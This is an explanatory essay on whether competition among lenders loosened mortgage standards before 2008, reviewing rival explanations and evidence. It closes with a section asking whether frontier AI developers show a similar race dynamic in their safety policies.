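The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mortgage lenders to make a reasonable, good-faith effort to find out whether the borrower could repay. This requirement applied to banks and other mortgage companies, so a lender could no longer gain customers by making liar's loans while its rivals asked for proof of income.

To make the duty easier to follow, the law created a category of "qualified mortgages" that regulators presume to be compliant. According to the Center for Responsible Lending's *A Smarter Qualified Mortgage* (2019), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau capped the borrower's debt payments at 43% of income for these loans, with three exceptions. Under this cap, a household that earned $6,000 a month could spend up to $2,580 of it on debt payments. A lender could exceed the cap, but it then faced a higher risk of being sued if the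 borrower defaulted.

DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon (2020), in *Regulating Household Leverage*, used this sudden change in the lender's costs to measure the rule's effect. Lenders charged only 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points more for loans above the limit, or $600 to $900 a year on a $600,000 mortgage, but the rule had a much larger effect on how many of these loans they made. DeFusco and colleagues estimate that it eliminated 15% of the affected market and led 20% of the remaining borrowers to take on less debt. That means that out of 100 borrowers who would otherwise have gone over the limit, 15 got no loan and about 17 borrowed less.

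These borrowers may not have been much safer as a result. *How a Rule to Protect Consumers Reduced Access to Credit*, a university summary by Rice Business, reports that the link between debt payments and default was much weaker than the rule assumed, so the limit reduced access to credit without reducing default rates. A borrower who spends 45% of a large, secure income on debt may be safer than one who spends 35% of a small, uncertain income.

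This evidence counts only against the 43% limit, not the wider duty to check incomes. *Why the Ability to Repay Rule Is Vital to Financial Stability* (2020), a law review article, defends the rule partly by examining how earlier state laws against predatory lending affected default risk. Unlike the 43% limit, those laws restricted the loan contracts themselves.

By 2020, the Bureau had announced that it would reconsider the limit, as Frame, Gerardi and colleagues explain in *Ability to repay a mortgage*. The Bureau later replaced the limit with a test that compares the loan's interest rate with the average rate for prime borrowers. A high rate may be a better sign of risk than the borrower's debt payments, but only if lenders price risk sensibly. If they compete by undercharging for risk, as Fannie Mae did with its guarantees before 2008, a larger number of risky loans will pass the test.

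### How lending moved to other firms

Capital requirements apply to banks, but many mortgage lenders are not banks. In *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) found that lenders without deposits, which economists call shadow banks, nearly doubled their share of new American home loans between 2007 and 2015. Many of the largest disappeared in the crisis, according to slides by Buchak and colleagues, and the sector then grew again.

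To see how much regulation contributed, the economists compared areas whose local banks were more or less exposed to four changes: higher capital requirements, stricter treatment of the right to collect mortgage payments, lawsuits over earlier mortgages, and the transfer of savings associations from the OTS to the OCC. Banks reduced their lending more in the more exposed areas, and shadow banks replaced part of that lending.

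Buchak and colleagues used a model of the mortgage market to attribute about 60% of shadow banks' growth to regulation and about 30% to technology. Online lenders charged interest rates 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points higher than other lenders did, so they seem to have attracted customers with convenience rather than lower prices. In a later model, Buchak and colleagues found that changes in capital requirements affected lending much less than disruptions in the market where lenders sell their loans did. Many borrowers moved from one type of lender to another.

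A shift in lending from banks to shadow banks does not necessarily loosen standards. Shadow banks also have to check whether borrowers can repay, and they sell most of their loans to Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or pools with a government guarantee, whose requirements are the same for every lender. But they still depend on short-term borrowing, as New Century did.

### Bank capital and private credit since 2025

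American regulators have begun to relax some of the minimums. In November 2025 they finalised a cut in an additional leverage requirement for the largest banks, to take effect in April 2026. They estimated that the cut would lower required capital by less than 2% at parent companies but by more than a quarter at their main bank subsidiaries. They argued that the old requirement discouraged banks from holding safe assets such as government bonds. The requirement on the parent limits how much of the freed capital can go to shareholders, but the subsidiaries can now take on more debt.

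The Federal Reserve also proposed in October 2025 to publish its stress test models and ask for comments on its scenarios. Publishing the models would make mistakes in them easier to find, but it would also help banks choose assets that look safer in the test than they are, as arrangers had done with the rating agencies' models.

Regulators in different countries compete too, and an international minimum binds everyone only if each country implements it. In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed its remaining Basel III rules until January 2027, because it did not yet know what the United States would do and was concerned about British banks' competitiveness.

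Some business lending has moved to private credit funds, which raise money from investors and lend it directly to companies. Two companies failed in September 2025, which led to concern about lending standards. First Brands made car parts, and Tricolor sold cars to people with poor credit and lent them the money. Each company allegedly used the same assets as security for more than one loan. The failures do not show that private funds check borrowers less carefully than banks do, because Tricolor had borrowed heavily from banks, and First Brands had borrowed from banks and other investors as well as private funds.

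Many private credit funds are also less fragile than the lenders of 2007. One common type in the United States, the business development company, may borrow at most $2 for each dollar of its own, which limits its total assets to three times its equity. Investors in many private funds cannot withdraw their money at short notice. But some loans let a struggling company add unpaid interest to its debt, as option ARMs did for homeowners, which can hide the company's trouble for years. Banks also lend to the funds, so they could still bear some of the losses.

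## Was it selection, or something else?

Lenders might have loosened their standards at the same time even if none had paid attention to the others. They all saw house prices rising, they could all borrow cheaply, and some expected the government to help if things went wrong. These explanations fit the broad facts about as well as competitive selection does. Choosing between them requires looking at details about which they predict different things, such as who lost money and which lenders loosened most.

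### Shared optimism about house prices

Foote, Gerardi and Willen, economists at Federal Reserve Banks, argue in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (2012) that mistaken beliefs caused the crisis. If borrowers, lenders and investors all expect house prices to keep rising, a risky loan looks safe because the lender can recover its money by selling the house if the borrower defaults. They reject the popular story that insiders knowingly sold bad loans to naive investors.

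One of their main pieces of evidence is a Lehman Brothers report from August 2005. It estimated the losses on a pool of new subprime loans under several house-price scenarios and gave the probability of each scenario.

| House prices over the next few years | Lehman's odds | Estimated loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Rise by 5% a year or more | 80% | 1% to 6% |
| Stay flat | 15% | 11.1% |
| Fall by 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

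Lehman's analysts understood how the loans depended on house prices, but they misjudged how likely prices were to fall. By 2012, after prices had fallen further than in Lehman's worst case, forecasters expected losses of about 22% on similar loans. Between 1890 and 2004, American house prices had risen by less than 1% a year after inflation.

If optimism was the cause, people inside the industry should have lost their own money too, and many did. Executives at Bear Stearns had invested heavily in the bank's two hedge funds that collapsed in 2007. By contrast, John Paulson, the hedge fund manager who made $15 billion betting against subprime securities, was an outsider who had never traded mortgages before.

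Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, looked for such evidence more systematically. They took the names of mid-level managers in the mortgage securities business from the attendance list of a large 2006 industry conference, then used public records to trace their home purchases and sales. They compared these managers with lawyers who did not practise property law and with stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders. The analysts worked for similar firms and probably received similar bonuses, so comparing the managers with them helps to separate the effect of beliefs about housing from the effect of having more money to spend.

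A manager who saw the crash coming could have sold a house before 2007 or avoided buying another. Between 2004 and 2006, the managers instead bought second homes and moved to more expensive houses. Their housing investments did significantly worse than those of the lawyers and analysts.

Cheng and colleagues could not see the managers' other investments, so some managers may have protected themselves by, for example, betting against housing shares. The managers also lived in different neighbourhoods from subprime borrowers and might have expected trouble only in the borrowers' neighbourhoods. Still, people who expected a national crash are very unlikely to have bought second homes in Southern California, where the managers' purchases differed most from those of the other groups.

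The history of risky mortgages also raises a problem for the selection account. Foote and colleagues point out that option ARMs dated from 1980 and made up a third of new mortgages in California by 1996. In 1990, about a third of the loans that Fannie Mae insured lacked full documentation, and a journalist was already blaming competition for loose lending. If competition were enough to loosen standards, the crisis should have come sooner.

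One answer is that competition helped loose lenders outgrow strict ones only while rising house prices kept defaults low.

But a national mood cannot easily explain why, after the 2004 exemption, lenders in the same states loosened their terms more in areas where exempt national banks had a large share of the market. Not everyone shared the optimism, either. The chief executives of Countrywide and Citigroup had doubts. Foote and colleagues also don't explain where the optimism came from, because they think economists have no reliable theory of how bubbles start.

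### How optimists gain market share

Selection can also make a market more optimistic. Suppose two investors bid for a $1 billion pool of subprime loans. Both accept Lehman's loss estimates, and both expect a loss of 5% if house prices rise. The optimist uses Lehman's odds. The pessimist puts the odds at 40% for a rise, 30% for flat prices and 30% for a fall. Their expected losses are:

optimist: 0.80 × 5% + 0.15 × 11.1% + 0.05 × 17.1% = 6.5%

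pessimist: 0.40 × 5% + 0.30 × 11.1% + 0.30 × 17.1% = 10.5%

The optimist can pay about $39 million more for the pool, so wins every auction. If prices then rise for three years, the optimist's returns beat expectations and clients bring in more money, while the pessimist owns nothing and loses clients. Neither has taken a risk that looked bad to them or changed their mind, but optimists now control more of the money.

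Shared optimism and selection can therefore occur together. To tell how much each contributed, a researcher would need to know what the same investors believed each year. If most of them became more optimistic, something changed their minds, but if their beliefs stayed the same while the optimists' funds grew, selection was the cause.

Cheng and colleagues found one pattern that fits the second possibility. Managers did especially badly on their own homes when they worked for firms whose shares later did badly. Perhaps the most optimistic firms had hired or kept the most optimistic people. But staff at failing firms were more likely to lose their jobs, and may have had to sell their homes at a bad time.

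A firm can also act on one group's optimism while another group in the firm has reason for alarm. Mortgage analysts at UBS published estimates showing that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out the BBB slices of subprime deals. UBS was creating and buying CDOs made of such slices. Its CDO analysts worked separately from the mortgage analysts and relied on past market prices, which came from years without a national fall in house prices. Foote and colleagues suggest that employees who saw the danger may have lacked a reason to speak up, or that nobody listened to them.

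### Deposit insurance and expected rescues

Insured depositors have little reason to ask what a bank does with their money, because the government will repay them if the bank fails. The bank's other lenders may worry just as little if they expect a rescue. If these guarantees caused the risk-taking, it should have been concentrated in firms whose lenders the government protected.

The earlier example of a cautious and a leveraged bank shows roughly how much a guarantee is worth. Both banks borrowed at 4%, and in an ordinary year the bank with leverage of 30 earned 34% on its equity while the bank with leverage of 12 earned 16%. If the leveraged bank had to pay 4.6%, its return would fall to about 17%, and it would lose almost all of its growth advantage.

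Whether lenders would demand that much depends on what they expect to lose if the bank fails. In the example's bad year, which has a 5% chance, the leveraged bank's assets fall short of its debts by about 1.6%. An extra 0.08 percentage points of interest would cover that loss on average. But if the bankruptcy destroys another tenth of the assets' value, lenders need an extra 0.6 points. A guarantee is therefore worth little when banks fail in an orderly way, but it can account for nearly all of the advantage when they fail chaotically.

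Fannie Mae fits this explanation well. Investors assumed that the government would back its debts, so it could borrow cheaply with little capital, and in 2008 the government did back them. The explanation works badly for the specialist mortgage lenders. New Century, for example, had no insured depositors, and nobody rescued it.

The large investment banks did not rely on insured deposits either, although their lenders may have hoped for a rescue. Wallison (2011) argues in *Dissenting Statement* that the rescue of Bear Stearns in March 2008 made investors expect the government to save every large institution. That expectation helps explain why Lehman's bankruptcy six months later was such a shock, but mortgage lenders had made the risky loans years before.

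### What chief executives stood to lose

Some economists blame the way banks paid their managers. The managerial incentives hypothesis, as Bhagat and Bolton (2011) call it, is that pay led executives to take risks that benefited them at the expense of long-term shareholders. If so, banks whose chief executives owned few shares should have done worst, and executives should have sold their shares before the crash.

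In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) studied 95 mostly large American banks. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options in their bank worth more than eight times that year's pay. Banks whose chief executives had more money at stake did worse in the crisis. A stake one standard deviation larger was associated with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower. Large cash bonuses and option awards made no clear difference.

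The chief executives did not sell their shares ahead of the crisis, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no record of any of them hedging those shares. By the end of 2008, the executives had lost an average of about $31 million each on their shares, though the median loss was about $5 million. The economists think the executives most likely took risks they thought shareholders would like.

Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) reply in *Paid to Fail* that losses in 2008 are incomplete evidence. They added up what the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman Brothers had received since 2000.

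| | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| From selling shares and options, 2000–2008 | $1.1 billion | $850 million |
| From bonuses, 2000–2007 | $300 million | $150 million |

That comes to roughly $250 million per executive, and neither firm could take the bonuses back. The executives had sold more shares before the collapse than they held when it came. Bebchuk and colleagues claim only that the executives had less reason to avoid their firms' failure, not that they expected it.

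Both findings can be true, because an executive who has already taken out $250 million can still lose a fortune on the remaining shares. But Bebchuk and colleagues studied only two firms, both of which collapsed, so their study cannot show whether executives at safer banks had taken out less. The comparison across 95 banks is better evidence on whether pay explains which banks did badly.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz also mention a possible link between pay and competition. If the stock market gave too much weight to short-term results, chief executives may have thought they would lose their jobs unless their banks grew aggressively. In that case, a large shareholding would not have made them cautious, because falling behind would also have lowered their bank's share price.

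### American housing policy

Peter Wallison, one of four dissenting members of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, blamed the government. In 1992, Congress required that a certain share of the loans Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought be loans to people with low or moderate incomes. The Department of Housing and Urban Development raised the required share from 40% in 1996 to 50% in 2001. Wallison argues that this and other policies forced the two companies, a federal mortgage insurer and many banks to compete for the same poorer borrowers, which lowered lending standards. He says the crisis would not have happened without these policies.

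His account is therefore also about competition, but he thinks the government started it. If he is right, standards should have fallen mainly at firms with government targets to meet, and countries without such policies should have avoided the same trouble.

Wallison's evidence comes from Edward Pinto, a former chief credit officer at Fannie Mae, who counted 27 million subprime and other risky mortgages, about half of all American mortgages. Wallison's *Dissent from the Majority Report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (2011), a set of slides for a Chicago conference, attributes the credit risk on 19.2 million of them to the federal government. That includes 12 million at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The 7.8 million not attributed to the government were larger loans on average and made up 41% of the total dollar value.

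The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, points out that Wallison's conclusion depends on this count, and that the count uses an unusually broad definition of a risky loan. Fiderer (2011), another critic, cites the data firm Lender Processing Services, which put subprime and Alt-A loans at 6.8 million in May 2010, or about 13% of all mortgages. By then, foreclosures had removed some of the worst loans. Fannie Mae's Alt-A loans also defaulted less often than those in private pools.

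Even an accurate count of who held the risk would not show why lenders made the loans. The Commission's majority, in a passage quoted in The American Spectator's *Peter Wallison vs. FCIC*, concluded that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had relaxed their standards to satisfy stock analysts, regain market share and secure generous pay. Fannie Mae's internal documents from 2005 support this. The private competitors that were taking its business also had no government housing targets to meet.

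Wallison disputes the claim that the two companies merely followed Wall Street. In comments reproduced by Econlib, an economics website, he says they had acquired at least $701 billion of non-traditional mortgages by 2001. If that figure is right, they were taking considerable risk before the subprime boom. But that risk-taking doesn't explain why standards fell so much further between 2004 and 2006.

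Foote and colleagues doubt that government policy changed enough to matter. The government had promoted mortgages with tiny down payments since 1944, when it began guaranteeing loans to returning soldiers. By the late 1960s, the average down payment on these loans was about 2%. In Massachusetts, down payments hardly changed in the years after 1994, when the Clinton administration began a campaign to increase home ownership.

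In *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, the other three dissenters, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, thought that badly designed housing policy had contributed to the crisis but could not explain it alone. They noted that Britain, Spain, Australia, France and Ireland also had housing bubbles, some larger than the American one. Wallison replied that housing losses abroad were small when those bubbles burst, because no other country had a mortgage market in which half the loans were risky. That may be true of home loans, but Irish banks lost heavily on commercial property, and HUD had no role in that lending.

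### Cheap money

Hennessey and colleagues list ten causes, and Thomas told the House Financial Services Committee that these were "individually necessary and together sufficient". The first is a credit bubble. From the late 1990s, China, other developing countries and oil exporters saved more than they invested at home and lent the surplus to the United States and Europe. Interest rates fell, and investors accepted less and less extra interest for taking risks.

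Low interest rates should loosen lending in many countries and markets at once, and this did happen. Loan terms eased for commercial property and heavily indebted companies as well as for homes, and large financial firms failed in several European countries. An explanation based only on rivalry among American mortgage lenders would not have predicted this.

The Federal Reserve's contribution is less clear. The economist John Taylor argues that it kept interest rates too low for too long and that the housing boom would otherwise have been much smaller. Ben Bernanke, then the Federal Reserve's chairman, replied that no simple formula can set the right rate. His predecessor, Alan Greenspan, added that the overnight rate the Federal Reserve controls has little influence on 30-year mortgages. Hennessey and colleagues consider the dispute unresolved.

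Competition among lenders is not one of the ten causes, but the three dissenters also wrote that Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Countrywide and their private competitors "all lowered the credit quality standards" of the mortgages they securitised, according to PBS's *Financial Crisis Commission Strikes Some Common Ground*. Cheap money can explain why all of them were able to do so, but not why some did so earlier than others, or why Wells Fargo refused to make option ARMs even though it could borrow more cheaply than most of its rivals.

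### Who borrowed the money

Economists also disagree about whether lenders became more willing to lend or borrowers more eager to borrow. In *The Consequences of Mortgage Credit Expansion* (2009), Atif Mian and Amir Sufi compared postcodes within the same county. Between 2002 and 2005, mortgage lending grew faster in postcodes where incomes were growing more slowly, the reverse of the usual pattern. Lenders seemed to be accepting people they would previously have turned down, as one would expect if competition was loosening standards.

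Manuel Adelino, Antoinette Schoar and Felipe Severino disagreed in *Loan Originations and Defaults in the Mortgage Crisis* (2016). They found that borrowing grew across all income levels, and that middle-class borrowers and people with good credit scores made up a larger share of defaults during the crisis than before it. These findings fit better with a general belief that house prices would keep rising than with a sudden surge in lending to the poor.

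The two sides partly measure different things. Suppose lending in poorer areas doubles from $10 billion to $20 billion, while lending elsewhere rises by two thirds, from $90 billion to $150 billion. Lending has grown faster in the poorer areas, but six sevenths of the new money has gone elsewhere.

They also disagree about the data. Mian and Sufi later argued that many people in poorer areas had overstated their incomes on mortgage applications, which would make the new borrowers look richer than they were. Wells Fargo's comparison of stated incomes with tax records shows that such overstatement could be common.

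Mian and Sufi suggested in 2009 that lenders who sold their loans may have checked borrowers less carefully without investors noticing. Foote and colleagues reply that sellers clearly labelled loans with unverified incomes and that investors bought them anyway. Their reply is convincing for those loans, but less so for loans that broke the lender's own guidelines, which buyers could not identify from a general warning in a prospectus.

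The selection account doesn't depend much on whether the borrowers were poor. Lenders also competed for middle-class customers, and most option ARMs went to people with good credit scores. But if borrowers everywhere wanted larger loans because they expected house prices to rise, lending could have grown rapidly without any lender fearing its rivals.

### Does competition make banks riskier in general?

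Michael Keeley's *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) makes the best-known argument that competition leads banks to take more risk. A bank with little competition expects years of high profits, which it would lose if it failed. Competition reduces those profits, so the bank has less to lose by taking risks.

Suppose a bank will owe its insured depositors $100 million at the end of the year. If it makes safe loans, they will be worth $106 million. If it makes risky loans, they are equally likely to be worth $116 million or $86 million. The risky loans are worth less on average, but the owners gain $16 million if they succeed, and the insurer covers the shortfall if they fail.

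| Value of the bank's future profits | Owners' expected value with safe loans | Owners' expected value with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million (little competition) | $16 million | $13 million |
| $2 million (strong competition) | $8 million | $9 million |

Keeley found that American banks with a high market value relative to their assets held more capital, and that large uninsured depositors accepted lower interest rates from them. Similarly, Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that banks with a low share price relative to their accounting value in 2006 did worse in the 2008 crisis, perhaps because they had less to protect. But Anglo Irish Bank took enormous risks even though investors valued it highly.

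John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló reached the opposite conclusion in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005) by considering what borrowers do. Banks with little competition charge higher interest, which gives borrowers more reason to take risks.

Suppose a business borrows $100 and chooses between two projects. One is certain to pay $112, and the other is equally likely to pay $116 or nothing. If it pays nothing, the business defaults and the lender bears the loss. At an interest rate of 5%, the safe project leaves the business $7, and the risky one leaves $5.50 on average. At 9%, the safe project leaves $3 and the risky one $3.50. The business switches to the risky project once the rate exceeds 8%, so competition that keeps the rate below 8% makes the loan safer.

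Both effects can operate at once, so the overall result depends on the market. David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo added in 2010 that lower interest rates reduce a bank's income from good loans, which it needs to cover its losses on bad ones. Where competition is already strong, this lost income can outweigh the benefit from safer borrowers.

In *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (2022), Mark Carlson, Sergio Correia and Stephan Luck found a way to measure the overall effect. In the late nineteenth century, founding a national bank required $50,000 of capital in a town of up to 6,000 people and $100,000 in a slightly larger one. When a new census put a town above 6,000, it became harder to open a competing bank there, but the requirement for existing banks did not change.

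Carlson and colleagues compared banks in towns on either side of the limit. Where entry was easier, banks lent more and the local economy grew more, but the banks also took more risk and were more likely to fail. The United States had no federal deposit insurance then, so competition can make banks riskier even without that guarantee. But these banks were small and local and did not sell their loans to distant investors, so the size of the effect may have been very different in 2005.

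### Selection without anyone intending it

In Keeley's account, bankers take risks because they have worked out that doing so is profitable. Selection can produce the same result without anyone making that calculation. The economist Armen Alchian explained why in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). When the future is uncertain, a firm cannot know which policy will earn the most. Some firms still make profits and survive, through skill or luck, and the industry comes to consist of firms that happened to suit the conditions.

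Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago and choosing their roads at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long the only people still driving are on that road. None of them knew where the petrol was, though they may look as if they planned well. If somebody moves the stations to another road, a different group will keep going.

Conditions between 2001 and 2006 favoured lenders with loose standards. One lender might have loosened its standards because its managers were optimistic, another because it expected a rescue, and a third because its software approved too many people by mistake. All three would have grown if they gained customers. Alchian also thought that firms copy rivals who seem successful because they have no better guide. Something similar happened in Ireland.

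Some of the rival explanations can be true alongside selection. Optimism or a guarantee can explain why a firm first took a risk, and selection can explain why the practice became common. The selection account is also hard to disprove, because it is compatible with almost any story about why firms took risks.

The account can still fail a test if one separates the growth of risky firms from changes inside firms. Let s be each lender's market share at the start and z the percentage of its loans that are risky. Let Z be the percentage for the whole market at the start, and let Δ mean the change over the period. If no lenders enter or leave:

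change in Z = sum of (s × Δz) + sum of (Δs × (z − Z)) + sum of (Δs × Δz)

The first sum is the change inside firms, the second is the effect of risky firms gaining market share, and the third is the effect of both happening together. Here is an example with two lenders:

| | Market share, start | Risky loans, start | Market share, end | Risky loans, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict lender | 80% | 10% | 60% | 20% |
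| Loose lender | 20% | 60% | 40% | 70% |
| Whole market | 100% | 20% | 100% | 40% |

Risky loans' share of the market doubles, from 20% to 40%. Half of that increase comes from changes inside the two firms and half from the loose lender's growth. The third sum happens to be zero.

To do this for American mortgages, a researcher would need the lender's name, the terms and the borrower's credit score for every loan, including those that banks kept. Neither main source is enough, because the federal records lacked credit scores and the records of private pools left out the loans that banks kept. The researcher would also have to track mergers and lenders that opened or closed.

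Even complete figures would leave some doubt about the causes. A lender with loose terms may grow because it has better software, as New Century did. A firm may loosen its terms because it is copying rivals or because its own managers are optimistic, and the order of events would help show which. Competition is the better explanation if lenders usually loosened soon after losing customers to a looser rival, while optimism is the better one if they loosened after local house prices rose, whether or not they had lost customers.

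### Which claims have the best evidence

From strongest to weakest, the main claims rank roughly as follows:

1. **Banks that looked unusually successful before a crisis tended to lose more in it.** Studies of profits, share prices and loan growth agree on this, and they cover several crises.
2. **Most people in the mortgage business did not expect a crash.** Lehman's odds and the managers' home purchases both support this, despite the private doubts of a few senior executives.
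3. **Competition led some lenders to take more risk.** The 2004 exemption and the nineteenth-century census limits provide good evidence of cause and effect, and company documents show managers reacting to rivals. How much of the subprime boom this explains is unknown.
4. **Cheap money made the boom possible.** The boom's spread across countries and markets fits this well, but the Federal Reserve's share of the blame is disputed.
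5. **Government guarantees encouraged the risk-taking.** The reasoning is sound and fits Fannie Mae, but the specialist lenders had no such protection.
6. **Risky firms' growth mattered more than changes inside firms.** The Irish figures suggest the opposite, and the American evidence is too incomplete to settle it.
7. **Badly designed pay made chief executives reckless.** Two failed banks provide some support, but the comparison across 95 banks contradicts it.
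8. **Without American housing policy, there would have been no crisis.** This depends on a disputed count of risky loans and does not explain why private lenders without housing targets loosened their standards so much.

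## Do competing AI developers show the same pattern?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Competitive selection would work among them only if some were less restrained than others, the less restrained ones grew faster, and their rivals copied them or lost ground.

### How competition could lower spending on safety

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that competition could lead AI companies to spend too little on safety. All three worked at OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT.

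Suppose a developer can finish a system in nine months, or in twelve if it tests the system thoroughly. If it had no rival, it might well take the extra three months, because an unsafe product would lose customers and lead to lawsuits. But if a rival is close behind, the developer could lose first place during those months. If it cuts testing to stay ahead, the rival's chances of finishing first fall, so the rival has a reason to cut testing too. Once both have cut testing, they are roughly level again, but both systems are riskier.

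Competing AI developers would show the same pattern only under certain conditions. Coming first must be worth much more than coming second, and Askell and colleagues concede that it may not be, since late entrants can learn from the leader's research. Safety work must take money and staff that could have gone toward finishing the system sooner. The developers must also be close to each other in progress, because a company with a long lead can take its time.

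Finally, the pattern requires customers, courts and regulators to fail to make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues thought that regulation and liability kept them from neglecting safety. They expected these pressures to be weaker in AI because customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm could fall on people other than the customer, and a large enough disaster would cost more than the company could pay. They presented this as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios, not a prediction.

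Whether a developer should be careful depends partly on what it expects its rival to do. In the paper's simple model, being careful is the better choice if:

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Here *p* is the developer's estimate of the chance that its rival will be careful. The outcome is worth *a* to the developer if both are careful, *b* if only the developer is, *c* if only the rival is, and *d* if neither is.

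Suppose a developer's payoff is 10 if it and its rival are both careful, 2 if only the developer is careful, 9 if only the rival is careful, and 4 if both hurry. The developer should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful. If other profitable businesses reduce the loss from falling behind, the 2 might become a 3, and the threshold would drop to one half. Wells Fargo could afford to refuse option ARMs for a similar reason. But if getting ahead of a careful rival is worth 12 instead of 9, hurrying is better whatever the rival does, so trust makes no difference.

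The developers in this model look ahead and choose deliberately. Selection doesn't require foresight or deliberate choice, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that a company might neglect safety without foreseeing the consequences. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) likewise treats a race to the bottom as a real risk whether or not anyone intends it.

### Anthropic's change of policy

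Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first safety framework in September 2023. A safety framework sets out the safeguards a developer requires at each level of AI capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this promise with commitments that depend on its competitors. The table summarises the three situations listed in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and its last row adds the case the list leaves out.

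| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its significant lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | To delay as needed until its own measures are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
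| Anthropic has no clear lead, and at least one such competitor lacks strong safety measures | No promise to delay |

Anthropic's main reason was that one company cannot control the overall risk. It wrote that if it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

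In a separate post, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly. A single company might also be unable to implement some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. For example, Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described the strictest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible".

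Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, blames competition more directly. He quotes Anthropic as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and argues that the company had no choice. That goes too far, because Anthropic changed its policy in response to a problem it expected, whereas Fannie Mae had already lost a large part of its market when it moved into riskier loans. Anthropic had also introduced its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at what it called reasonable cost. The policy change is good evidence that a developer fears falling behind if it shows restraint, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had already fallen behind.

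Under this wording, the least careful competitor also has a lot of influence. The promise in the table's second row applies only if *all* the relevant competitors have strong safety measures. If there are five competitors, and each independently has an 80% chance of having such measures, the chance that all five do is only 33%. Countrywide's matching policy had a similar weakness.

Anthropic later softened the change. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the list does not cover. It had added this point in April and called that revision mostly a clarification. Unlike the earlier promise, this wording leaves the decision to Anthropic's managers.

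### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

Ten months earlier, in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI had said that it may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the risk to the world anyway and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve.

OpenAI set conditions for lowering its safeguards in response to another developer's release. It must rigorously confirm that the release has happened, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", a condition it included to avoid a race to the bottom. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after OpenAI published the framework.

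OpenAI's reasoning works best for deliberate misuse. Suppose 100 people want help with a cyberattack, and 90 of them can already get it from a rival's unprotected model. If OpenAI dropped its safeguards, it would help at most ten more. The reasoning is much weaker for accidents, because a second poorly controlled model can do damage of its own.

Countrywide loosened its lending terms to match its competitors', while OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards stronger than those of its least careful competitor. That competitor would still determine how far OpenAI could lower them. If safeguards were scored out of 100 and OpenAI's scored 80, a rival's release with safeguards at 50 might allow OpenAI to drop to 51, provided that it met the other conditions. A later release at 30 might allow it to drop further.

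OpenAI wrote in 2026 that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of how it managed the most serious risks. The company promised to announce any use of the clause, so outsiders should be able to tell if it does use it.

### What developers have copied from each other

AI developers have worried that their rivals lack safeguards, but they have also copied some from each other. Anthropic claims that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within a few months of its first one, and that some companies later added filters like Anthropic's to block requests for help with biological weapons. Anthropic had hoped for this and called it a "race to the top".

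The timing of developers' safety frameworks roughly fits the pattern. OpenAI published its first in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before a summit in November 2023, so they may all have been responding to that request. Similarly, the banks could have loosened their standards at the same time because they all saw house prices rising.

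Exceptions that let a developer relax its safeguards when a rival is less careful may also have spread. A footnote in Anthropic's October 2024 framework allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar clause six months later. The similarity doesn't prove copying, since two companies with the same worry could easily arrive at similar wording.

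The clearest recent case of matching involves outside evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting independent evaluators work inside it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to the Indian news agency ANI. The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had already examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier that year. Because that review came before Altman's promise, it is not evidence that OpenAI has kept its word.

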